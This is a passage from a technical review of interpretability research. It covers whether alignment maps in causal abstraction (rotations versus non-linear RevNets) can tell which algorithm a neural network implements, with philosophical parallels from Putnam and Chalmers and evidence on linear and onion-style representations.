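Then they trained networks to use one of the algorithms. This works like DAS in reverse. The map stays fixed at the identity, and gradient descent changes the network's weights until swapping the values of chosen neurons has the effects that the algorithm requires. They assigned 12 neurons in the second layer to each variable. The resulting networks solved the task with more than 99.9% accuracy.

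In the network trained to use And-Or-And, the identity map and rotations both gave that algorithm a perfect score in the second layer, while And-Or scored about 0.75. In the network trained to use And-Or, that algorithm scored perfectly and And-Or-And scored about 0.65. With the RevNet, the two algorithms' scores were almost equal in the first network and both perfect in the second. A researcher relying on the RevNet could not have told which algorithm either network had learned.

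This is the most direct evidence in the paper that flexible maps erase real differences, because the right answer was known. It is weaker evidence in favour of rotations, because training had put the variables into separate groups of neurons. The identity map assumes this arrangement, and a rotation can easily express it. A network trained without this constraint might encode the variables in a way that a rotation can't express as easily.

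### Indirect object identification

Sutter and colleagues then tested language models on indirect object identification, a task Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023 when they traced how GPT-2 Small solves it. A typical prompt reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with *Juana*. If the second sentence says Juana gave it, the model should continue with *Kristi*.

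The algorithm under test has one high-level variable, which records the order of the names. If A is the person mentioned first and B is the other, the names in the prompt above run A, B, B, because B does the giving, and the answer is A. When A does the giving, the names run A, B, A, and the answer is B. If the source is a sentence about two other people in which the first-mentioned person gives something to the second, copying the variable from it into the mango prompt should change the answer from *Juana* to *Kristi*.

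Only the first tokens of the two names count as possible outputs. The patched model therefore has to rank one name above the other rather than pick the right word from its whole vocabulary, and guessing scores about 50%.

The experiments used models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The interventions took place at each model's middle layer, and the variable was given half of the latent coordinates. Each map was trained for two passes over a million interventions.

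Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a RevNet as the map, the algorithm could be aligned to models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect at every size when the models had random weights. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before it. The paper's proposed explanation is that small models trained for a long time crowd their hidden states into a few directions, which would make it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

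When the source and base have the same order of names, the swap replaces the variable's value with an identical one, so it changes nothing in the algorithm. To get a perfect score, the patched random model must give the correct name in these cases, but without the swap it does so only by chance. The swap therefore has to correct the model's mistakes, and the information needed to correct them can only have come from training the map.

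They also tested maps of different depths on checkpoints from the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well, but its IIA dipped at step 1,000. They suspect that the model was then predicting words mostly by their frequency, so its hidden states had little influence on its output. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect alignment later in the model's training.

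The rotation scored close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Its score rose roughly with the model's accuracy on the task, though it was sometimes higher than that accuracy. This pattern may be a reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn their intuition about it into an argument.

Depth and width are also only rough guides to how complex a map is. Hidden states in this model have 1,024 numbers, so a rotation has about 524,000 free parameters. A one-layer RevNet with the experiments' width of 64 has only about 131,000 weights, again assuming one hidden layer in each of $F$ and $G$. The RevNet is more flexible in that it can bend the space, but it has fewer parameters.

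### How far the results go

A high IIA from a RevNet is poor evidence about the network, and a low IIA may be little better because training may have stopped too early. For the random model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of a run of about 7,800 steps, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 6,000 might have concluded that the algorithm didn't fit. The two smaller models also needed higher numerical precision and a larger learning rate for training to converge.

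Other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model gave similar results. Sutter and colleagues tested five versions that differ only in their random seed, using a one-layer RevNet, and found perfect alignments in most cases. They could not find a good alignment for one version, even though it had learned the task. They attribute this to the training of the map, which they had not tuned extensively. If they are right, a model that can do the task failed the test because of how the map was trained, even though models that can't do the task had passed.

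The maps did more than memorise their training examples, since they also scored well on sentences that were not in the training set. The table in the existence proof doesn't specify how to map new inputs, so the theorem doesn't explain this success, and the paper leaves open what made the maps generalise. However, the names in the test sentences also appeared in the training sentences, and for the random model the alignment failed when the names were new. The perfect scores on random models therefore show only that a flexible map can supply the missing algorithm for familiar names.

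Some evidence on non-linear maps also comes from larger models. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that scored interpretability methods on models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the track on locating high-level variables, one team made significant gains with two methods that used low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the hidden state. These gains alone don't show whether the projections describe the models better or merely have more freedom to fit them.

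The competition closes one of the gaps in the Pythia experiments, because its hidden test set for indirect object identification uses names that don't occur in the public data. A map that works only for familiar names would score lower there. But the benchmark includes only model-task pairs where the model is at least 75% accurate, so it can't show whether the same methods would have scored just as well on models that had learned nothing.

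## Older triviality arguments about physical computation

Long before anyone trained an alignment map, philosophers were arguing about overly free mappings as they tried to say what it takes for a physical object, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, that the usual answer was so permissive that even a rock carries out every computation of a certain kind. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to run the right program, which would imply that a rock has a mind if it runs every program.

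### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The programs in Putnam's argument are finite-state automata, which have a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. The simplest kind takes no input, so its starting state determines every later state. On the usual account, an object implements an automaton if its physical states can be mapped to the automaton's states so that they follow one another as the rule requires. *Computation in Context* (2024) calls this the simple mapping account and notes that it fits many kinds of computational model.

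Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it.
2. We can therefore divide a period, say from 12:00 to 12:07, into seven one-minute stages. The sets of total states that a rock passes through in these stages, $s_1$ to $s_7$, don't overlap.
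3. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Let the physical state $a$ be "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$", and let $b$ be "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". Map $a$ to A and $b$ to B. The rock now goes through the right sequence.
5. Each stage causes the next, because the rock's state, the laws of nature and the outside influences on the rock together determine what it does.

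The same recipe works for any other object and any other automaton of this kind. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a less detailed argument. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, under the right interpretation. He inferred that computation depends on an observer's interpretation and is not intrinsic to physics.

Putnam then turned to automata with inputs and outputs. A rock can't implement these, because the object has to respond correctly to its inputs. But he argued that any object with the right responses implements every automaton that would respond in the same way. Chalmers illustrates this with two automata that take a number as input. One always outputs zero. The other checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, a device that implements the first also implements the second.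 His argument is the closest precursor to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, who also start from a system that solves a task and conclude that it implements rival algorithms for that task.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping describes only one run. In a real implementation the transitions are lawful, so an object in any state that maps to A would go into one that maps to B, even in circumstances that never arose. The rock might have entered a total state that belongs to neither $a$ nor $b$ if something had jolted it at 12:03. Putnam's mapping also gives no physical counterpart to any automaton states that this run never reaches, so nothing in the rock corresponds to the transitions between them.

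This requirement rules out the rock, but Chalmers shows that an object with a clock and a dial can meet it. The clock reliably runs through a fixed sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone leaves it. Each dial setting starts a new lawful sequence, and these sequences can cover all the automaton states that the first one missed. Any such object therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

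For automata with inputs, the object needs a dial and an input memory, which is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A written list of the inputs would be enough. Because the memory's state identifies the whole input history, the mapping can assign to it whatever state the automaton would have reached after that history. The device that always outputs zero then counts as testing for primes, even under the stricter definition. The 2025 theorem uses injectivity for the same purpose, since it means that each hidden state identifies the input that produced it.

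Chalmers concludes that the automata themselves have too little structure. He proposes automata whose states have several components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. An implementation must have a distinct physical region for each component, and its transitions must follow the automaton's rules for every combination of component values.

Putting an input memory in every region no longer works. Suppose three regions hold the records $a$, $b$ and $c$, and each adds the latest input $I$ to its own record, giving $aI$, $bI$ and $cI$. The first component's next value will usually depend on all three components' values. But the first region holds $aI$ whatever the other two held, so no mapping from that region can give the right value every time.

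A mapping can succeed if every region copies all three records, so that each region holds $abcI$. Chalmers admitted that such a system would satisfy his definition without really performing the computation. But its records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start, and the system would no longer fit in the known universe. Chalmers was satisfied that no realistic system could meet the definition this way, but he still thought it needed another condition, perhaps that a single uniform mechanism underlies each transition. He left open how to state that condition. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories designed to avoid Putnam's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker form of it.

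### Why the 2025 theorem survives the reply

Interchange interventions test for much the same things that Chalmers required, since they combine values from different runs and can change one variable at a time. The map in the theorem passes this test for every combination of values. In this respect the theorem is stronger than Putnam's argument, which covered only what actually happened.

The map uses the same principle as the tripling records, because each latent coordinate identifies the entire hidden state. The size does not grow rapidly here because the theorem treats activations as real numbers, and a single real number can encode a record of any length.

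Because computers round numbers, the explosion would return for algorithms with many steps. Take 81 possible inputs and an algorithm with two variables in each of three successive layers. The construction needs 81 different values per coordinate in the first layer, 531,441 in the second and about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ in the third, far more than a 32-bit number can take. But researchers often test algorithms with one or two variables in a single layer, for which 81 values are enough. Chalmers's argument that a false implementation would be too large to exist therefore doesn't apply to these small algorithms.

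His requirement of distinct physical regions would still exclude the theorem's map, because a latent coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer and so is not a region of the network. In the XOR network, neuron $a$ holds the answer and neuron $b$ holds the first bit. If the algorithm's variable stores the first bit and has to be one of these neurons, neither neuron passes the test. Copying $b$ from input 10 into a run on 00 leaves the output at 0, but the algorithm gives 1. Copying $a$ from 10 into a run on 01 leaves the output at 1, but the algorithm gives 0.

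The theorem therefore holds only if the map can define what counts as a part. Requiring the parts to be neurons would prevent this, but it would also exclude rotations, including the one used to locate both equalities in the hierarchical-equality network. Chalmers suspected that his requirement was too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores a variable wherever there is free space, and it still runs its program. He left open how far the requirement can be relaxed without admitting false implementations, and the dispute over alignment maps is a version of that question.

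### Implementation and explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm for its task. They define implementation in two stages. A translation first re-expresses the system in new variables without losing information, as an alignment map does for hidden states. Researchers then group these variables into larger ones and ignore differences that don't matter to the algorithm. The definition leaves open which translations to allow, and Geiger and colleagues are inclined to allow all of them.

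Their reason is an interventionist view of explanation, in which explaining something means knowing how to control it and what would happen if things were different. By that standard even a bizarre translation is faultless, because it specifies how to edit the network so that its output follows the algorithm, and it allows an edit to one variable without disturbing the rest. They suggest reading the theorem as a recipe for this kind of control.

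The edits can be strange, as one of their own examples shows. A circuit solves hierarchical equality by computing the final answer directly from the four inputs. It also computes whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. The answer and the first equality together determine the second equality, so one can translate this circuit into the two-equality algorithm. But to set the first equality to True in that algorithm, one must hold the circuit's unused node at True and also replace the answer node's rule with one that computes whether the second pair matches.

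Many people would deny that this circuit uses the two-equality algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about good explanation, which they treat as a further question. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and a good explanation should help them predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she uses the two-equality algorithm, she should also be able to solve the task with shapes and arrows, because she only has to apply a comparison she already makes to the arrows. A translation tailored to the old inputs would give no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore want explanations to use "vehicles native to how the system works". They think this requirement may partly justify restricting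 maps to linear ones, but they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

They also give a reason why accuracy alone can't select the right algorithm. Suppose a network wrongly treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with that exception written into it would fit the network perfectly, though it seems natural to say that the network runs the two-equality algorithm and misjudges the pair. Anyone who wants to call the network's answer a mistake has to prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it fits less well.

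This position is consistent, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim. If we already know that a network solves its task, the claim adds almost nothing. Interpretability researchers usually want an explanation, and for that Geiger and colleagues offer an aim but no test. They also describe the spurious maps as strikingly difficult to find. That was true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but training did find such maps for untrained language models, so researchers can't rely on that difficulty to filter out bad explanations.

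### Which edits count as interventions

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises a related problem for causal models in general. It begins with a dialogue about two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia claims that A causes B and predicts that if Omar intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again until A stays as it was, and she declares her prediction confirmed.

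Her prediction could never have failed, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if its results match her model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the data gathered without intervening also passes every experiment.

The rule is hard to avoid because it follows from four requirements that all look reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
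- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the model's causal graph doesn't count as an intervention at all.

To make the model testable, one has to give up at least one of these. One option is to count any action that gives a variable the right distribution as an intervention on it, even if the action also changes other things. Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a model in which raising total cholesterol by one unit raises a heart-disease score by half a unit. In their invented data, an action that raises only LDL cholesterol by one unit raises the score by two, which refutes the model. But sensible models may fail this test too. Another option is to count only the simplest action that achieves the change.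 A study of smoking, for instance, would leave out people who took up exercise at the same time. But the measure of simplicity must then come from outside the model, or the reasoning becomes circular again.

Jørgensen and colleagues see neural networks as an exception, since it is clear what it means to set a neuron's activation. But the exception doesn't extend to high-level variables, because someone has to decide which edits to the neurons count as setting $v$. Training an alignment map settles this by favouring edits whose results match the algorithm's predictions. If the map is unrestricted, this procedure is very close to Sofia's rule. If the map is a rotation, the procedure can fail, because the same projection has to work for every pair of inputs.

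### Natural properties

Another way to block these mappings is to allow only natural properties. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning they mark real similarities between things, while most are arbitrary groupings. Putnam's state $a$ looks arbitrary because it groups whatever physical states the rock was in during four separate minutes, and the codes in the theorem's map look no less arbitrary.

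Chalmers considered this reply but didn't adopt it, because he saw no suitable objective distinction between natural and unnatural states. He thought the reply needed such a distinction if having a mind is an objective matter. Geiger and colleagues add that naturalness can't come from the interventionist view, since an unnatural mapping provides just as much control.

Interpretability may not need a distinction as deep as Lewis's, because a good explanation can depend on what people want to predict. But the criterion for naturalness must at least be independent of the algorithm under test. Otherwise, a researcher could call any coordinates natural if they made a favoured algorithm fit. The network's architecture could provide an independent criterion. Neurons are the most obvious natural parts, but searching among them can miss variables that researchers can find by rotating the coordinates,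 and most researchers use linear subspaces instead.

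## The case for restricting maps to linear ones

There are several arguments for using linear maps. They don't all support the same ones, because "linear" covers more than rotations.

### Rotations and other linear maps

Standard DAS uses a rotation, but in practice it needs only part of one. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns just the orthogonal vectors that span the variable's block. Other work relaxes the restriction to rotations. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses an invertible symmetric matrix plus a constant vector, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix.

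The extra freedom of a general invertible linear map has a legitimate use when a network stores variables in directions that aren't orthogonal. For example, suppose it adds $v_1 \cdot (1, 0)$ and $v_2 \cdot (0.8, 0.6)$ to the hidden state. To swap $v_1$ without disturbing $v_2$, the projection $P$ has to leave (1, 0) unchanged and send (0.8, 0.6) to zero. A general invertible linear map can provide such a $P$, but a rotation can't, because its projection removes only what is orthogonal to the block.

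But a general linear map can also amplify small differences. Suppose the hidden state is $(a, b)$, where $a$ is 0.1 if the input has some property and −0.1 if it doesn't. $b$ is 0 on every input, and the network answers Yes only if $b$ exceeds 1. A researcher tries to get a Yes by copying the property from an input that has it into a run on an input that lacks it. The two hidden states differ by (0.2, 0). If the map is a rotation, swapping one rotated coordinate changes the hidden state by the projection of this difference onto a line, which is never longer than the difference itself. This changes $b$ by at most 0.1, when the line is at 45 degrees, which is too little to reach the threshold of 1.

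The map that sends $(a, b)$ to $(a, b - 10a)$, with the first latent coordinate as the block, turns the base into (−0.1, 1) and the source into (0.1, −1). The swap gives (0.1, 1), and the inverse map turns this into the hidden state (0.1, 2), so the network answers Yes. The map has converted a difference of 0.2 in $a$ into a change of 2 in $b$, although nothing in the network connects the two. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that general linear maps can fit spurious features in this way, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

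A compromise is to limit how much a swap can stretch a difference, as measured by the operator norm of $P$, the largest factor by which $P$ can lengthen any vector. Rotations always give a norm of 1, and any linear swap with that norm can also be made by a rotation. The skewed variables need a norm of about 1.7, and the amplifying map has a norm of about 10, so a limit of 2 would allow the skewed variables and exclude the amplifying map. It would also exclude genuine variables whose directions are less than 30 degrees apart, and no theory determines where the limit should be.

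The limit has to apply to the swap, because dividing all the latent coordinates by 100 reduces the norm of the alignment map a hundredfold but leaves every swap unchanged. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) avoids this problem in a related setting by requiring linear maps both from hidden states to outputs and from outputs back to hidden states, each with a norm of at most 1. For an alignment map, the same two limits would allow only rotations and reflections.

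### What the next layer can read

Each neuron in an ordinary layer first takes a weighted sum of the hidden state. In a transformer, the attention and feed-forward components also start with a matrix multiplication, usually after normalising the hidden state. If a variable lies along a direction, any of these components can read it in one step. A non-linear map might extract information that the network would need many more layers to recover.

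The trouble with this argument is that a non-linear function follows the weighted sum. If $a$ and $b$ are bits, two ReLU neurons are enough to tell whether they differ:

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1).$$

The XOR of two bits $a$ and $b$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and no threshold on a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can separate the two cases. The next layer can still use this variable almost as easily as it can use either bit. Sutter and colleagues argue more generally that because networks compute non-linear functions, there is no prior reason to expect them to encode variables linearly.

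A defender of linearity can answer that the network hasn't computed the variable yet. At this layer it stores two bits, and only the next layer computes whether they differ. On this view, a linear search finds the point where a variable is ready for use. Looking for that point is reasonable, but it makes linearity part of the definition of "represents".

The argument also supports linear maps in general, including those that amplify, rather than rotations in particular, because a weighted sum can pick out a variable as easily from skewed directions as from perpendicular ones. And the argument concerns only what later layers could read, since their weights may ignore a direction that a linear map finds.

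### Little room to learn the task

The second argument is that a linear map has limited capacity. As the XOR example showed, it can't look up a separate answer for every pair of inputs. Probing researchers used the same reasoning earlier. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Hewitt and Manning, who recovered the syntax trees of sentences from hidden states and kept their probe linear so that it would not learn to parse sentences by itself.

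A linear map's capacity depends on the size of the block. If the hidden state has 1,024 numbers and the block has one coordinate, all that matters about a rotation is the line it determines, which has 1,023 free parameters. A general linear map has twice as many, because it also determines which differences are ignored. If the block takes up half the coordinates, as in the experiments on indirect object identification, the choice of subspace has 262,144 free parameters even for a rotation.

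In those experiments the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues infer that linear maps may also "learn the task" to some extent. They add that earlier studies, including the original work on DAS, sometimes found above-chance scores on random networks. Restricting the map to a linear one therefore reduces its contribution to the score but doesn't remove it, so linear scores, like non-linear ones, need a baseline from an untrained network.

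### Scores that rise as the network learns

The rotation's score also rose as the largest Pythia model learned the task, while the deepest RevNet scored near 100% throughout. This suggests that the rotation, unlike the RevNet, was measuring something in the model, but Sutter and colleagues could not turn that intuition into an argument.

It is hard to prove, partly because a score can track accuracy without explaining anything. Accuracy tracks itself perfectly, yet it can't show which algorithm a network uses. The pattern does count against the possibility that the trained model encoded the order of the names in a form no rotation could capture, since the rotation's score would then have stayed low. This is evidence that the model encodes one variable linearly at one layer.

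A better test is whether a class of maps can distinguish rival algorithms. In networks trained to use either And-Or or And-Or-And, rotations passed this test and the RevNet failed. However, the training had made the trained algorithm's variables easy to find with a rotation.

### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The remaining argument for linear maps is that research outside causal abstraction has found linear features in many networks. This argument's strength depends on what the linear representation hypothesis means. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that its meaning varied among them.

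Elhage and colleagues popularized the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 for the idea that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In 2024 Smith distinguished a strong version, which says this is true of all features, from a weak version, which says it is true of some. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not among the features it covers.

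Park and colleagues gave a more precise account in 2024, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as *king* and *queen*. As the survey presents it, their account contains three claims:

- **Subspace:** the differences between the members of each pair all lie in a shared subspace.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept from the hidden state.
- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the hidden state changes the concept.

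Park and colleagues showed that the three fit together if one measures lengths and angles with an inner product that puts concepts at right angles when they can vary independently. In the network's ordinary coordinates, these concepts may not be at right angles, and a rotation would then be the wrong map for separating them. This may matter little in practice, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

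Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn proposed a different definition in 2024, under which a representation is linear if the network combines features by adding their vectors and expresses a feature's intensity by the length of its vector. This definition doesn't require each feature to have a single direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats changes of angle as compatible with the hypothesis, as long as intensity scales linearly. DAS can accommodate a feature that fills a plane by giving its block two coordinates.

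Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is testable only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The first result alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence of non-linear encoding.

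A feature is linearly represented if some linear function predicts it within a stated error. Whether the network uses that representation is a separate claim, which takes an intervention to test. Most evidence from probes supports only the claim that a feature is linearly represented, but researchers who restrict DAS to linear maps also need the network to use that representation.

### Why training might produce linear features

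In a language model's last layer, there is a simple reason to expect linearity. The model scores each token by multiplying the final hidden state by that token's vector, so the odds between two tokens depend on a linear function of the hidden state:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{king} \mid x)}{p(\text{queen} \mid x)} = h_L \cdot (u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}}).$$

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024 that training with this output function and the cross-entropy loss promotes linear structure. As Lee and colleagues point out, such results apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle of the network. Nobody has explained this mismatch. The suggestion that networks tend to use information they can retrieve with little computation would apply to every layer, but the survey calls it largely speculative.

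Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study how linear features develop during training. In their model, inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They compare the vector from the average hidden state for red circles to the average for red squares with the same vector for blue shapes. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, $\alpha$, is 1 if changing the shape moves the hidden state in the same direction for both colours, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. A lower $\alpha$ means a probe trained on red shapes will do worse on blue ones. If blue squares and circles are four standard deviations apart, the probe's error on them is, in theory, about 2% at $\alpha = 1$ and 12% at $\alpha = 0.6$.

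For a two-layer linear network, under symmetry assumptions about the data, they solve the equations of training exactly. The final value is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the ratio of how strongly the inputs vary with the combination of shape and colour (red squares and blue circles against the rest) to how strongly they vary with shape alone. $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the outputs the network must learn. If the network learns to report shape and colour separately, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the shape direction ends up perfectly consistent. If both ratios are a quarter, $\alpha$ ends at 0.6. Training therefore produces linear features to the extent that the data and the task separate the concepts.

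The same reasoning suggests why rotations fail in the last layer of the hierarchical-equality network, where the answer depends only on whether the two equalities agree. In a layer that encoded only this answer, changing $v_1$ would move the hidden state in opposite directions depending on whether $v_2$ is True or False. The two directions would have a cosine of −1, so no single linear direction could represent $v_1$.

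Yang and colleagues also prove that concept directions are less consistent after the activation function than before it, in very wide networks with either of two common types of activation function. They report the same effect in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. Theory therefore supports approximate linearity under certain conditions, which an arbitrary high-level variable may not meet.

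### Hypothesis, safeguard or definition

Researchers may restrict maps to linear ones because they hypothesize that networks encode features linearly. That hypothesis needs evidence for the particular feature and layer under study. A failed search for a linear map can't settle the matter, since the variable may be absent or encoded non-linearly. Trying a non-linear map may not settle it either, because one might succeed in both cases. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma" in the title of their 2025 paper. Without the linear restriction, they see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise examining that trade-off case by case.

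If linearity is a safeguard against overfitting, its justification depends on how linear maps score on untrained networks and on algorithms that a network is known not to use, not on whether networks encode features linearly. Any other restriction that did as well on these controls, such as a limit on how much the map can stretch or a requirement that a non-linear map be small, would be equally justified.

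If a layer is defined to "represent" a variable only when a linear map can isolate it, no experiment can refute the linearity requirement. Its defenders have to show that the definition identifies something useful, such as what the next layer can read in one step. They must also accept that a network may have all the information needed to compute a variable without representing it. Another reason to use linear maps is convenience, which requires no claim about networks. Sun and Toneva say that their theory doesn't need a linear measure of similarity, and that they chose one because it is easy to compute.

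The evidence so far best supports linearity as a safeguard against trivial abstractions. Rotations are safer than general linear maps because they cannot amplify small differences between activations. A high score from a rotation is therefore stronger evidence that the network represents the variable than the same score from a RevNet, but a low score doesn't show that the network lacks it.

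## Representations that linear searches miss

A linear alignment map can isolate many of the features that researchers describe as non-linear. A linear swap works if a variable adds its own vector to the hidden state in dimensions that nothing else uses, even if the vectors for its different values trace a circle or any other shape. The swap can fail when several variables share the same dimensions.

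### Storing position by size

The clearest example of such sharing comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single hidden state after each one. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units, in which trained gates control how much of each new token enters the hidden state. Their networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Each high-level variable is the token at one position in the sequence.

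The smallest networks stored every position in the same dimensions, at different sizes. A toy model from the paper shows the idea. It adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.16. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). After the sequence B, A, B, the hidden state is

$$1\cdot(0,1,0) + 0.4\cdot(1,0,0) + 0.16\cdot(0,1,0) = (0.4,\; 1.16,\; 0).$$

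The second entry is the largest, so the network outputs B. It then reads its output back in and subtracts B's vector at full size, which leaves (0.4, 0.16, 0). Now the first entry is the largest, so the network outputs A and subtracts 0.4 of A's vector. That leaves (0, 0.16, 0), so it outputs B. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The scale has to shrink by more than half at each step, because otherwise the later tokens could together outweigh the next token to be output.

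No linear swap can reliably replace the second token in this toy model. Take the base A, A, C, whose hidden state is (1.4, 0, 0.16), and two possible sources:

- The source A, B, C differs from the base by (−0.4, 0.4, 0). Copying its second token should change the output to A, B, C.
- The source B, A, C differs from the base by (−1, 1, 0). Its second token is also A, so copying it should change nothing.

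The second difference is 2.5 times the first, so a linear swap moves the hidden state 2.5 times as far in the same direction. The result for A, B, C therefore lies on the straight line between the base and the result for B, A, C. If the swap works for B, A, C, both ends of that line decode as A, A, C. The network picks each token by comparing linear scores, so every point between those ends also decodes as A, A, C, and the swap fails for A, B, C.

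To test the real networks, Csordás and colleagues first used a version of DAS that also learned how many rotated coordinates to give each position. They then tried giving a subspace to each pair of neighbouring tokens. Their third intervention followed the onion idea. To replace a token at position $j$, it adds the difference between two token vectors, scaled for that position:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

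Training determines the vectors $e$ and the scales $s_j$. The scales change mainly exponentially with position and can differ between neurons, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the toy model, changing the second token from A to B means adding 0.4 times (−1, 1, 0). The table shows how often the patched network produced exactly the right sequence, averaged over five runs.

| Neurons in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
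|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion intervention | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks did the task with 95% to 100% accuracy. The larger ones had room for a separate subspace for each position. A network with 64 neurons doesn't have room for a distinct direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions, but an onion needs only 30 directions. Comparing the first and third rows is a little unfair, because the first test swaps about half the positions at once, while the onion test changes one token at a time. But the test in the second row also changes one token at a time, and it too fails in the small networks.

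The onion intervention outperformed the linear swap without having more capacity. For a network with 64 neurons, it has about 2,200 trained parameters, while the rotation and its assignment of coordinates have about 2,700. It does have an advantage, because the researchers specify which token to remove, which they don't do for the linear swap. However, a separate probe that removes tokens one by one read the whole sequence correctly 97% of the time in these networks, so the networks do encode the old token. A linear probe read the sequence correctly 1% of the time, and an ordinary small neural network 4%.

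The intervention's success would be weak evidence by itself, since it also scores 94% on the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. But the networks' gates provide separate evidence. In a network with 64 neurons, the gates close gradually and together as the sequence goes on, which would produce the shrinking scales, whereas in one with 1,024 neurons, individual gates shut sharply at different positions.

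Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that didn't receive their own outputs as input, and so couldn't peel. In the 64-neuron version, the linear search over pairs reached 95% and the onion intervention only 41%, so at this size the linear search can succeed and the onion intervention can fail. The RevNet alignments with untrained language models included no such contrast.

It is unclear how far this finding extends. An onion representation gives access to its contents only in a fixed order, which suits repeating a list but few other tasks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models also need to compress information, because they have far more features than dimensions, but did not test any transformers.

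### Circles and helices

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months.

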